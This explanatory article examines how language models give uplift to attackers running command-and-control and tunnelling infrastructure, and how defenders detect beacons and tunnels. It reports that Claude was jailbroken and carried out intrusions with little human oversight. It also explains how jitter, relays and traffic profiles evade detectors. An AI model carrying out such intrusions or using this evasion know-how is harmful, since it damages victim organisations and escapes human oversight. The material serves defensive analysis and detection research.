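# How language models help attackers build and run command-and-control and tunnelling infrastructure

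## What attackers need once they are inside a network

Command and control (C2) is how an attacker sends instructions to computers they have broken into and receives the results. It comes after the break-in and before the theft or damage the attacker came for. Most C2 software is well known, and much of it is free. Some attackers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write, set up and operate this software. How much the models help depends on how much an attacker could do without them.

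### Where command and control begins

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing company opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. A small program starts on the clerk's computer and contacts a server that the attacker rents. Until the server answers, the attacker only has a program running on one machine and cannot see what is there. Once it answers, they can find out which user is logged in, which other machines they can reach and which shared folders contain passwords. They use a carelessly stored administrator password to get into a file server, and from there they reach the machine that manages everyone's accounts. They copy the customer records over several days. On Friday night they start ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, on every machine they control. Nearly all of this consists of sending commands and receiving results, so a company that cuts the connection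 on the first morning has only one computer to clean.

Defenders have a standard way of dividing such an attack into stages, called the "kill chain". Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the American defence company Lockheed Martin, set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drawing on attacks the company observed between 2004 and 2010. In their seven stages, the attacker researches a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs a program that will stay on the machine, opens a command-and-control channel (the sixth stage), and only then pursues the original objective. They call it a chain because the attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

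In a similar documented case, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked another federal agency's network in 2023 as a test (CISA, 2024). The team got in through a web server that the agency had failed to patch, and installed a remote access program on a machine behind it. They had access to one part of the network for months, but could not get into the Windows computers because they had no passwords for them. They then got into that part by sending an employee a phishing email. There they installed a simple program and used it to load a more capable one. A bug in one of the programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual. After five months the team announced itself to the agency's security centre, which did not appear to be investigating.

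Some attacks don't need a channel of this kind. A worm that spreads and does its damage automatically has its instructions built in. An intruder with stolen keys to a cloud service can often just log in and download the data. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes some criminals who did this. But an attacker who wants to explore an unfamiliar network and make decisions as they go usually needs a lasting channel.

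### The parts of the system, and why the connection starts inside

The implant is the program on the compromised machine. It receives commands, carries them out and returns the output. The command-and-control server queues the commands and collects the output. The operator chooses the commands, typically using a management panel, a screen that lists the compromised machines and what each has sent back.

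Attackers often put a relay, a machine that only passes traffic along, between the implant and the server. The victim's records then show the relay's address instead of the server's. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that when attackers chain several relays, a defender can usually identify only the last one. Relays are also easy to replace. When administrators at the agency in the 2023 test began investigating suspicious traffic, CISA's team reinstalled its program with a new relay and carried on.

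Firewalls and address translation make it difficult for an attacker to connect to the implant from outside whenever they have an order to give. A firewall usually rejects unrequested connections from the internet but allows most outgoing ones, because employees need to browse the web and fetch their mail. With address translation, the computers in an office commonly share one public address, and the router keeps a table of the connections they have opened so that it can pass each reply to the right machine. The router cannot deliver a message from outside that matches no entry in the table.

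An implant that opens the connection itself avoids both obstacles. The firewall treats the connection like an employee's visit to a website, the router adds an entry to its table, and the server's orders come back as replies. This is why Hutchins and colleagues, describing the sixth stage, say that compromised machines typically have to call out to a server on the internet. However, the operator must wait for the implant to check in before giving it orders, and the repeated check-ins, known as beaconing, form a pattern that defenders can look for.

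The arrangement also depends on the victim's rules for outgoing traffic, known as egress filtering. In the 2023 test, most of the agency's machines, including those that controlled its user accounts, could reach large parts of a commercial cloud service, and CISA listed this first among its findings. A payroll server rarely needs to contact arbitrary addresses on the internet, and if the rules block such connections, an implant on that server cannot reach the attacker.

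### Command channels and tunnels

A command channel lets the operator give orders to an implant, but only for tasks the implant can perform. A tunnel carries other traffic by wrapping one network protocol inside another. The operator can then run an ordinary program, such as a remote desktop viewer or a database client, on their own computer and have its traffic come out inside the victim's network. MITRE's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) gives two reasons for the technique: to get past filters and detection, and to reach systems that would otherwise be out of reach.

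A command channel is enough to steal the files on one laptop with internet access. An intruder who already has a valid password for an internal server may need only a tunnel to it. An attacker needs both when the valuable machines cannot reach the internet, which is common in well-run networks. CISA's team faced this in 2023 in one part of an agency's network. It put implants on a few of the servers that had internet access, then used tunnels to reach others that had none, including some of the agency's most sensitive.

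Command-and-control and tunnelling overlap in practice. Many command-and-control packages include a tunnelling feature, and many implants hide their orders inside web traffic or the lookups that turn website names into addresses, which is a form of tunnelling. Commercial remote support software, which helpdesks use to take over an employee's screen, can provide a command channel without any custom implant, and MITRE catalogues its abuse as a separate technique. Command-and-control and tunnelling therefore differ in purpose, and the difference matters when judging what an AI system contributed, because helping an attacker write an implant is different from helping them reach a closed-off server.

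### What attackers could obtain before language models

Much of the command-and-control software that attackers use comes from the security industry. Companies hire "red teams" to attack them and report the weaknesses, and these teams want software that works like real attackers' software. The best-known product is Cobalt Strike, which includes a server, implants and an interface for the operator. Its maker, Fortra, sells it only to vetted customers, but criminals obtained older versions and distributed cracked copies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service forced an organisation of more than 100,000 people offline, and Microsoft traces the attack in part to a cracked copy. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years.

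Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group spent two years getting hosting companies to take down servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of cracked copies fell by that amount. But attackers could still download other frameworks for free, including Metasploit, Sliver, Mythic and Havoc. Remote access trojans such as AsyncRAT and QuasarRAT, which give an attacker lasting control of a machine, are also free. The security company Recorded Future ranks red-team tools by the number of servers it detects for each. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), most of the top twenty were wholly or partly open source, and two of the three main exceptions had leaked onto criminal forums.

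The latest figures suggest that attackers can easily replace one tool with another. Spamhaus, which tracks the servers behind spam and malware, reports in its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) that Cobalt Strike servers fell by 68%, to 1,110, between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Sliver servers rose by 58%, to 3,008, and took first place in Spamhaus' ranking. Spamhaus does not know whether takedowns or a change in attackers' habits caused the shift. Recorded Future, which counts differently, still attributed about half of all red-team tool servers to Cobalt Strike in 2025 and placed Sliver outside its top five, so neither ranking deserves much weight on its own.

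Attackers mostly build tunnels with tools that system administrators and programmers also use, such as ngrok, Chisel, FRP and Plink. A web developer might use one to show a client an unfinished site running on a laptop. MITRE records that the criminal group FIN6 has used Plink and that Scattered Spider, another criminal group, has used both ngrok and Chisel. Attackers also used Iodine, which hides traffic inside DNS lookups, in a campaign against corporate remote-access equipment.

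Attackers who don't want to run their own infrastructure can rent it. In "malware as a service", developers supply the malicious program, servers and control panel, and customers pay to use them. Recorded Future counted eight of the ten leading password-stealing programs of 2025 as working this way. LummaC2 remained the most prevalent of these programs despite an international police operation against it in May. Other developers sell the software outright. Spamhaus describes one such program, PureRAT, which has been on sale in underground forums since 2023 and records keystrokes, captures the screen and collects passwords. Some criminals also turn infected computers into relays and charge others to send traffic through them.

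Attackers still use these existing tools. Remote access trojans and red-team frameworks made up more than 84% of the activity among the twenty families that Spamhaus saw most often in early 2026, and the four largest (Sliver, AsyncRAT, Remcos and Cobalt Strike) all predate ChatGPT. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists AsyncRAT, Remcos and Cobalt Strike in its top ten for the first halves of both 2025 and 2026. These counts include only families that the companies know how to recognise, so they would probably miss a tool that a model wrote last week for a single attacker. The presence of Sliver on a server also doesn't show whether a person or an AI system set it up.

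### What counts as uplift

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, including computer code, to produce text in answer to a request. With a coding assistant, the user describes what they want, and a language model writes, explains or corrects the code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose the next step. An attacker might use a coding assistant to write an implant, and an agent can do part of the operator's job.

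Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker using the best tools available without it. Anthropic defines it more briefly, as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without. The longer definition makes clear that an attacker without a language model can still use tools such as Sliver, Chisel and a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, and can rent whatever else they need.

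When a language model writes a working tunnelling program for an attacker who could have downloaded Chisel in a minute, the gain in what the attacker can do is close to zero. The new program may well be less reliable, since nobody else has tested it. The gain looks large if the comparison is with an attacker who has no tool. A statement that "AI wrote a working tool" therefore describes what the model can do, but assessing uplift also requires knowing what the attacker would have used instead and how much worse they would have done with it.

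The same reasoning can hide a real gain, though, if "does the same job" refers only to features. Defenders know the popular tools well, and Recorded Future observes that open-source code can be easier for security products to detect, so a private tool with the same features may be worth more to an attacker than the public one. The gain also depends on the attacker's skill. Somebody who has run Cobalt Strike for years gains little from a model's explanation of how relays work, but a beginner who could never get a free framework running may gain a great deal. No single figure can describe the uplift from a given model, because it varies with the attacker and the task.

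Examining an attacker's tools can fail to show how a language model helped. In an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, MITRE records that the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, connect to victims' machines through tunnels, and also used the existing utility Chisel. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that Claude went beyond giving advice and carried out intrusions with little human oversight. MITRE notes that the scanners and password crackers in that campaign were also open-source programs. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* quotes Anthropic's explanation that capability increasingly comes from "orchestration of commodity resources". If that is right, any help Claude gave in these cases was mainly with the operator's work, and a search for novel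 malware would have missed it.

Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. It gives no formula for these, but its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 make their meaning fairly clear. Speed is how quickly an attack proceeds; one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale is how many victims an attacker can handle; a lone French-speaking hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Depth is how far the attacker gets within each target; for example, criminals who did not understand a victim's unusual systems left the model to work them out.

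None of these operations relied on a wholly new technique, but Anthropic argues that they now take less labour. It estimates that campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is an expert estimate about cases that Anthropic selected as its most notable, and no one observed the same intruders attempting the same networks using Sliver and Chisel without AI. The three-hour breach also began with a stolen credential, so its speed is weak evidence of how much AI helped with command and control in particular.

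## How beaconing works and how defenders detect it

An implant has to contact its server repeatedly, whether a person or a language model wrote it, and every contact leaves a record on the victim's network. Even a program that no security product recognises may stand out if it calls one address every minute all night. This limits what an attacker gains from a private tool.

### One check-in, step by step

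On the clerk's computer from the earlier example, the implant waits, say for a minute, and then opens a connection to the attacker's server. It sends an identifier that distinguishes the clerk's machine from those of other victims, and checks for orders. Usually there are none, so the server sends a stock reply, the connection closes and the implant goes back to waiting. If the operator has queued an order, for example to list the running programs, the reply contains it. The implant carries out the order and sends back the output.

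Implants differ in when they send back a command's output. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) says that Cobalt Strike's implant sends the output in a separate request once it is ready. Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* describes an implant that holds the output until its next check-in. If that implant checks in every hour, on the hour, and the operator asks for a list of files just after ten o'clock, the implant collects the command at eleven and delivers the list at twelve.

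The request and the stock reply hardly change from one idle check-in to the next, so the number of bytes in each direction stays almost constant. Defenders can look for this consistent size as well as for regular timing.

### Interval and jitter

A short interval between check-ins gets the operator quick answers but makes the implant easier to detect. An implant that checks in every five seconds does so 17,280 times a day. Hourly check-ins total only 24 a day and are easy to overlook on a busy network, but an order then waits half an hour on average before the implant collects it. Exploring a network takes many small steps, each of which depends on the result of the last, so twenty steps take less than two minutes at the five-second interval and most of a day at the hourly one. That delay is acceptable to an intruder who only wants to keep access, but probably not to one who plans to start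 ransomware on every machine within days.

Early attack tools kept one connection open all the time. Active Countermeasures, a security company that develops detection software, explains that defenders learned to look for connections that lasted days, so attackers switched to brief, repeated ones. These were also conspicuous, because they were more regular than a person's web browsing. An implant that connects exactly every 30 seconds makes 8,640 evenly spaced connections in three days.

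Attackers responded with jitter, a random variation in the wait between beacons. They set it as a percentage of the interval, but tools apply that percentage differently. Cobalt Strike only shortens the wait, so a 40-second interval with 25% jitter gives waits of 30 to 40 seconds. If a tool varies the wait in both directions, a 20-second interval with 50% jitter gives waits of 10 to 30 seconds.

Jitter blurs the pattern but doesn't remove it. For the second part of *Malware of the Day*, Active Countermeasures ran Cobalt Strike implants in a laboratory and recorded the traffic. With an interval of 30 seconds and no jitter, 2,859 of an expected 2,880 daily connections came exactly 30 seconds apart. With 25% jitter, the waits formed a hump between 22 and 30 seconds that peaked at 26, as the company had predicted. With maximum jitter, the hump was much less distinct, but the waits stayed within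 the predicted range.

The company also tried sending the traffic through two relays. When the implant alternated between them, each relay received a call about every 60 seconds, as if from one slower implant. When the implant chose at random, the gaps between calls to each relay fell near multiples of 30 seconds, and each multiple occurred about half as often as the one before. Both patterns are as mechanical as the original, but someone who knows only the simplest form of beaconing could miss them.

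### How RITA measures regularity

RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics) is a free, open-source program from Active Countermeasures for finding command-and-control traffic. It reads logs from Zeek, a network monitor that writes a line for each connection, recording which machines communicated, when, for how long and how many bytes they exchanged. RITA groups together the lines for each pair of internal machine and outside destination. According to Active Countermeasures' *Intro to RITA v5!*, RITA examines the previous 24 hours of traffic every hour.

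For each pair, RITA measures how regular the gaps between connections are. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) describes the two statistics RITA uses for this. Both start from the gaps sorted from shortest to longest. Q1 is the value a quarter of the way up the list, Q2 is the median, and Q3 is the value three quarters of the way up.

Bowley skewness measures whether the gaps spread evenly around the median:

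(Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

Bowley skewness is 0 when Q1 and Q3 lie equally far from the median, and it approaches 1 when Q3 lies much farther away. The median absolute deviation measures how widely the gaps spread. It is the median of the distances between each gap and the median gap.

Suppose the gaps between an implant's check-ins are 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 seconds. Q1 is 59, Q2 is 60 and Q3 is 61, so the skewness is (59 + 61 − 120) / 2, which is 0. The distances from the median are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their median is 1. A person visiting a news site clicks a few times in quick succession, reads, and comes back later, which gives many short gaps and a few very long ones. If those gaps are 2, 5, 20, 180 and 900 seconds, the skewness is (5 + 180 − 40) / 175, or about 0.83. The distances from the median are 18, 15, 0, 160 and 880, and their median is 18.

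| Gaps in seconds | Q1, Q2, Q3 | Bowley skewness | Median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 59, 60, 61 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 5, 20, 180, 900 | 5, 20, 180 | about 0.83 | 18 |
| 58, 59, 60, 61, 900 | 59, 60, 61 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 200, 400, 600, 790 | 200, 400, 600 | 0 | 200 |

The third row shows the same implant on a laptop that slept for 15 minutes. The average gap rises from 60 seconds to almost 228, but neither statistic changes. RITA uses these statistics instead of the more familiar mean and standard deviation because they ignore extreme values. In the fourth row, the gaps are perfectly symmetrical but not at all regular. Only the deviation shows this irregularity, so RITA needs both statistics.

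Defenders also need to judge the deviation relative to the interval. If an implant checks in every hour with 25% jitter, and every wait between 45 and 60 minutes is equally likely, the deviation is 225 seconds, far more than the 18 seconds for the person reading the news. But divided by the median gap, the deviation is about 0.07 for the implant and 0.9 for the reader.

RITA now uses more than these two numbers. On pkg.go.dev, the Go programming language's documentation site, *beacon* (2018) lists fields for the skewness and dispersion of the gaps in an early version. On the same site, *config* (2024) documents version 5.0.8, which combines four weighted scores. These cover the timing of the connections, the sizes of the transfers, how many hours of the day the connections appear in, and the shape of their histogram (the chart of how often each value occurs). RITA then raises or lowers the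 result for other reasons, such as the rarity of the destination. It sorts connections into bands from "low" to "critical", and a connection can reach the top band only through these adjustments.

The settings also include a minimum number of connections for a pair, since two or three are too few to judge regularity. Sohail ran into this limit when he generated regular traffic resembling Cobalt Strike's for 60 seconds at a time. RITA gave it a score of 0 because each run produced fewer than 12 connection records. One of his programs sent about ten requests a second, but RITA counts connections, and many requests must have shared one. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the traffic is irregular or that there are too few connections to tell.

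Slow implants are hard to detect with any tool that looks at one day at a time. An implant that checks in hourly makes 24 connections a day, but one that checks in daily makes only one, which leaves no interval to measure. Defenders can look back over several weeks instead, but they then have to store more data and will find the intruder later.

### Looking for a rhythm

Measuring the gaps between connections works poorly when two programs on one machine contact the same destination. Suppose an implant contacts a large hosting company every 60 seconds, and the clerk's browser also loads pages from there. The browser's connections fall between the implant's and break up the 60-second gaps, even though the implant still connects every 60 seconds.

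Spectral methods deal with this by looking for repetition across the whole record. The analyst divides the day into seconds and marks each second in which a connection began. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly the connections repeat at each frequency. The implant produces a peak at one cycle per minute, while the browser's irregular connections add a low background at all frequencies. In autocorrelation, a related test, the analyst shifts a copy of the record by 60 seconds and counts how many marks coincide with those in the original.

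BAYWATCH, which researchers at IBM presented in 2016, used the two methods in sequence. It first discarded popular and trusted destinations. For each remaining pair of source and destination, it computed a spectrum and kept only peaks stronger than those it found after randomly shuffling the same data. It then used autocorrelation to confirm the remaining periodic signals and ranked the results using other evidence, including whether the domain name looked like a random string of letters.

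Jitter weakens this approach more than one might expect, because each wait begins where the last one ended and the errors add up. If the waits vary evenly between 50 and 70 seconds, a single check-in is typically about 6 seconds off. After 25 check-ins, the implant is typically 29 seconds off a strict schedule, which is nearly half a cycle, so the peak spreads out and sinks towards the background. The quartiles of the gaps are no worse after a thousand check-ins than after twenty, because each gap is measured from the previous check-in and the errors don't accumulate.

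The *network beaconing framework* from the software company Elastic uses a variance test to find frequent beacons and an autocorrelation test to find infrequent ones. According to its documentation, allowing more variation finds more beacons but also raises more false alarms. Beacon Huntress, a free tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (CMU SEI), instead groups similar gaps between connections into clusters. The user sets how close the gaps must be and how many connections make a cluster, according to CMU SEI's *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress*.

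### What encryption leaves visible

Timing and size became important to defenders because encryption hid the content of the traffic. Most web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser's address bar, and so do many implants. An observer on the network cannot read the attacker's commands or their output, but can still see both addresses, when the connection began and ended, and how many bytes went each way.

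Defenders can also see how the connection was set up. Before encryption starts, the client sends a ClientHello message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Programs differ in what they list and in what order, so the message works as a rough fingerprint of the software that sent it. The widely used JA3 method turns selected fields into a short code that defenders can compare with a list. Some browsers now shuffle the order of the fields, which changes the code every time. The newer JA4+ sorts the fields first, which gives a more stable result.

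A fingerprint usually identifies a software library, and harmless programs use the same libraries as malicious ones. Sohail's test traffic came from a common Python component. Its JA3 fingerprint showed that no browser had sent it, but didn't match any entry in a public list of malicious fingerprints. The method is most useful when a fingerprint points to software that is unusual for the machine, such as a Python program on a computer in the accounts department.

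The ClientHello usually also names the website the client wants, although a recent extension can encrypt that name. Since 2018, TLS 1.3 has encrypted most of the other set-up messages, including the server's certificate, which earlier detectors relied on. A company can still read the content by routing its traffic through a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts it. In Sohail's experiment, this exposed everything down to individual database queries and file paths. It also exposes employees' private messages, which is one reason many organisations inspect only part of their traffic.

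Where the content is readable, small mistakes can reveal an implant. In one of Active Countermeasures' tests, the implant identified itself as Internet Explorer 8, a browser from 2009. RITA raised the connection's score because no other connection on the network did the same. The company warns that specialised or badly configured software can trigger the same flag.

### Combining many clues

Two studies from 2025 use machine learning to combine clues of this kind. Readers need three measures to understand the results. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025), which surveys 44 detection studies, defines all three. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert.

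Parssegny and colleagues, some of whom work at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, tried to detect Cobalt Strike without reading the content of its traffic. This is difficult because Cobalt Strike lets an attacker choose a profile that makes its traffic resemble a visit to a well-known website. The researchers consulted a collection of more than 120,000 Cobalt Strike implants that the security company NCC Group had found on the internet between 2018 and 2022. They chose Cobalt Strike's default profile and profiles that imitated Amazon, the burger chain Smashburger and jQuery, a piece of code that many websites load.

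They then attacked their own Windows machine, taking screenshots, listing files and extracting passwords, and recorded the traffic. For comparison, they used scripted visits to the real sites and several hundred thousand harmless connections from datasets at three universities. They described each connection using NetFlow, a standard format in which network equipment summarises traffic. Version 5 gave them packet counts and total sizes for both directions combined, while version 9 separated the directions and added the sizes of the smallest and largest packets the client sent. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to distinguish the attack traffic from the harmless traffic.

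The first results were too good because the model had learned to rely on two flaws in the data. Malicious connections were faster because both ends of the attack ran in the same laboratory, and they came from Windows machines, while the harmless traffic came from Linux machines. The researchers removed the features that revealed these differences. The table shows the results after this change, with the attacks mixed into general traffic.

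| Imitated site and protocol | Version 5: precision | Version 5: recall | Version 9: precision | Version 9: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, encrypted web | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Smashburger, encrypted web | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Default profile, encrypted web | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Default profile, DNS lookups | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Packet sizes contributed most to detection. An idle check-in using the Amazon profile always had the same minimum size, which made it easy to find. When the implant sent back stolen data, the client sent more than it received, whereas a real Amazon shopper receives more than they send. All the profiles in the study imitated activities in which the client mostly receives, and the researchers acknowledge that this made detection easier.

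The detection models did less well on five recordings of real attacks from 2023. In one, the attacker had used a jQuery profile, and the model for jQuery performed almost perfectly. The other four used profiles that the models had not been trained on, and performance fell. Recall recovered to between 0.87 and 0.97 only after the researchers trained new models on those same recordings. Defenders can do this only for profiles that are already known, so the weaker result is the better guide to how detection would perform against an attacker who writes a new one. A language model might make writing new profiles easier.

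Alageel and Maffeis (2025), in *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, use the context of a connection to detect targeted attacks, in which a skilled group breaks into a chosen organisation and stays hidden for months. Their system, EarlyCrow, summarises all the traffic between one machine and one server. It adds information about how the machine normally behaves, who else contacts the server and, when the traffic is readable, which web addresses the machine requests. This gives about a hundred features, which also go to a random forest.

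The data came from a public collection and from malware that the researchers ran on a disposable computer, or sandbox, between 2019 and 2021. To test the system fairly, they trained it on some malware families and tested it on others, including Cobalt Strike and Emotet. The malware tended to look up few domain names and often connected directly to an IP address, which ordinary browsing rarely does. It sent data in bursts separated by pauses.

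In a test on encrypted traffic and unfamiliar targeted malware, EarlyCrow had a false-positive rate of 0.74%. Its reported recall of 92.81% is the average of its recall on malicious and legitimate traffic. Based on the published percentages, EarlyCrow appears to have flagged 38 of 44 malicious traffic summaries, or about 86%, and 4 of 538 legitimate ones. An older method that the researchers rebuilt for comparison raised no false alarms but caught only about 14% of the malicious summaries.

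These are good results from a small test. A fifth false alarm would have raised the false-positive rate to 0.93%. Performance also varied by malware family. EarlyCrow found both Cobalt Strike servers, seven of the thirteen Emotet servers and two of the six for OnionDuke, a tool of the Russian group APT29. It missed StrongPity's only server, whose encrypted traffic looked like normal browsing.

Another reason for doubt is that each recording covers only the first 15 minutes of a connection, so an implant that checks in hourly would appear once or not at all. On the clean machines, new connections typically started within about a second of each other, which suggests someone was actively browsing. An office computer running only its updaters at three in the morning would produce quite different traffic, perhaps more like the malware's.

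The short window probably also explains why the two studies disagree about whether infected machines mostly send or receive data. Most of the targeted malware in EarlyCrow's data received over three times as much as it sent, while Cobalt Strike's victims sent more than they received. Attackers load extra tools onto a machine soon after breaking in and take data out later.

### Why most alerts are false

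Even a false-positive rate below one per cent can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because a large company has an enormous number of connections and very few of them belong to attackers. Suppose its computers form 1,000,000 pairs with outside destinations in a day, and 10 are malicious. A detector with a recall of 90% finds 9 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless pairs. The security team receives about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

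Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Improving recall hardly helps, because catching every attack would add only one true alert to the 9. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. At EarlyCrow's false-positive rate of 0.74%, the same company would get about 7,400 false alarms a day.

The Cobalt Strike study looks better by this standard. For the Amazon profile, a precision of 0.99 corresponds to one or two false alarms among 74,000 harmless connections, or about 20 in a million. A security team could check that many. But the harmless traffic was several years old and came from universities, and a company with different software might well see more false alarms. Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is malicious. In the study, about one connection in 460 was malicious. In the example above, only one pair in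 100,000 is malicious, so the same detector would have a precision of about 0.3.

Parlanti and Catania recommend a summary measure based on precision and recall for data in which attacks are rare, but none of the 44 studies they reviewed included it. They also found that the standard test datasets lean towards the late stages of an attack, such as the damage itself, when detecting a beacon no longer helps much.

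Most false alarms come from legitimate software. Computers check the time against a central clock at fixed intervals. Operating systems and browsers look for updates, antivirus programs fetch new definitions, and mail and chat programs check for new messages. Printers report their toner levels to the manufacturer. Like an implant, each of these contacts a server, usually finds nothing to do and waits before trying again. AI agents that call remote services add another kind of automated traffic, as Sohail's study shows. In *Beacon Huntress*, CMU SEI tells users of its tool to investigate every address the tool lists, since some will be harmless.

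### Narrowing the list

Regularity alone therefore cannot identify an implant, so defenders have to combine it with other evidence. The easiest to check is how common the destination is. If four thousand computers in a company contact the same server every hour, it is probably Microsoft's or an antivirus company's. If only the clerk's computer does, defenders should find out why. RITA adjusts its scores for this measure, labelled "prevalence", and also records when anyone on the network first contacted the destination. Active Countermeasures reasons that a connection more than 90 days old probably serves some business need, while one that appeared a few hours ago is worth checking.

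Continuing the example, suppose the team keeps only alerts about destinations that are both rare and new, and that this removes 95% of the false alerts and one of the 9 real ones. The list shrinks from 1,009 entries to about 58, of which 8 are real. These proportions are invented, but a filter that is inaccurate by itself can still help this way if it discards harmless connections far more often than malicious ones, and for reasons that have little to do with timing.

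Both tests have weaknesses. If an intruder puts implants on hundreds of machines and points them all at one server, that server looks popular. The age test can miss an intruder who stays long enough. CISA's team kept access to one part of a federal agency's network for months, and by then a connection to an unchanged relay would have looked established. Both tests also need a long record of the whole network, so RITA switches them off when an analyst loads a single recording.

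Defenders can reduce the work further with lists of trusted destinations. For example, *Network Beaconing Identification* describes a filter in Elastic's beacon detector for blocks of addresses known to belong to Microsoft. This removes a lot of work because Microsoft's software produces so much regular traffic. However, companies of this size also rent servers to the public, so a trusted block may contain an unvetted customer.

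For the alerts that remain, the best evidence is on the computer itself. Network records show that the clerk's machine contacted a server every minute, but not which program made the connections. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, records the program. Active Countermeasures' BeaKer collects Sysmon's network events from many machines, so an analyst can look up which program opened a suspicious connection. If it was the antivirus program, running from its usual folder with a valid signature, the analyst can close the alert within a minute. If it was a spreadsheet program, or a file that appeared in a temporary folder on the morning the clerk opened the invoice, the connection is almost certainly malicious.

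This check requires the tool to be installed on the machine, and many devices, including printers, cameras and firewalls, cannot run it. It is also inconclusive when an attacker uses a legitimate program. Remote support software, for example, has a valid signature, runs from its proper folder and contacts its maker's servers on a schedule, so the analyst has to ask the helpdesk whether anyone there installed it.

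## How tunnelling works and how defenders detect it

Tests for beaconing rely on regularly timed traffic, which a tunnel often lacks while someone is using it. Traffic surges when the operator copies a folder and almost stops while they read the files. Defenders therefore have to look for other traces, which vary with the protocol that carries the tunnel.

### One packet through a tunnel

Suppose the attacker from the earlier example has a password for the company's file server and wants to use its desktop remotely. The file server has no internet access, and the firewall rejects remote desktop connections from outside. The clerk's computer can reach both the web and the file server, so the attacker installs a tunnelling program on it. The program opens an encrypted web connection to the attacker's relay and keeps it open.

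When the operator clicks on a folder, their remote desktop viewer creates a packet that describes the click and is addressed to the file server. The operator's end of the tunnel encrypts this packet and puts it inside another packet, as part of an ordinary web reply. The outer header shows only the relay's address, the company's public address and the port numbers of a web connection. The firewall matches the outer packet to a connection that the clerk's computer opened, and lets it in.

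The tunnelling program on the clerk's computer then strips off the outer packet, decrypts the inner one, reads the real destination and passes the click to the file server. The server logs the connection as coming from the clerk's computer. The picture of the open folder travels back the same way.

Engineers call this wrapping encapsulation. Iodine, the DNS tunnelling tool, wraps complete packets. Many other tools send only a connection's contents and destination, and the program at the far end builds new packets. In both cases the firewall applies its rules to the outer protocol, so a rule against remote desktop has no effect. The last part of the route is still an ordinary remote desktop connection. A defender who records traffic inside the network can see it and investigate why a clerk is using a server's desktop.

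### Four ways to carry the traffic

SSH is the encrypted protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines and run commands. It can also forward other traffic using a built-in feature, so an attacker may not need to install anything. MITRE records that the group Magic Hound tunnelled remote desktop sessions over SSH. TEMP.Veles, the group behind the Triton malware, used SSH tunnels to run remote desktop sessions and to move its tools around the victim's network.

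Web tunnels come in two forms. In the example above, a machine inside the network connects out to the attacker. In the other form, an attacker who has broken into a public web server leaves a script there that extracts traffic from incoming web requests and forwards it to internal machines. The tool reGeorg carries remote desktop, SSH and Windows file sharing this way. It needs no outgoing connection because a public web server has to accept requests from anyone.

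The Russia-linked group Sandworm used both forms against a Ukrainian infrastructure organisation in 2022. According to TechRepublic's *Sandworm, a Russian Threat Actor, Disrupted Power in Ukraine Via Cyberattack*, the group put Neo-reGeorg, a successor to reGeorg, on an internet-facing server around June. A month later it installed its own tunnelling program, GOGETTER, which connected the victim's network to the group's command server and survived reboots. MITRE ATT&CK's *2022 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* adds that the group disguised GOGETTER as a legitimate system service and encrypted its traffic with TLS. Sandworm later reached a machine that hosted the control software for the victim's substations. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, conclude that the group probably tripped the substations'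 circuit breakers, which caused a power cut.

DNS tunnels hide data in DNS lookups, which almost every network allows because most online services depend on them. The group Chimera sent Cobalt Strike's commands through both DNS and encrypted web traffic.

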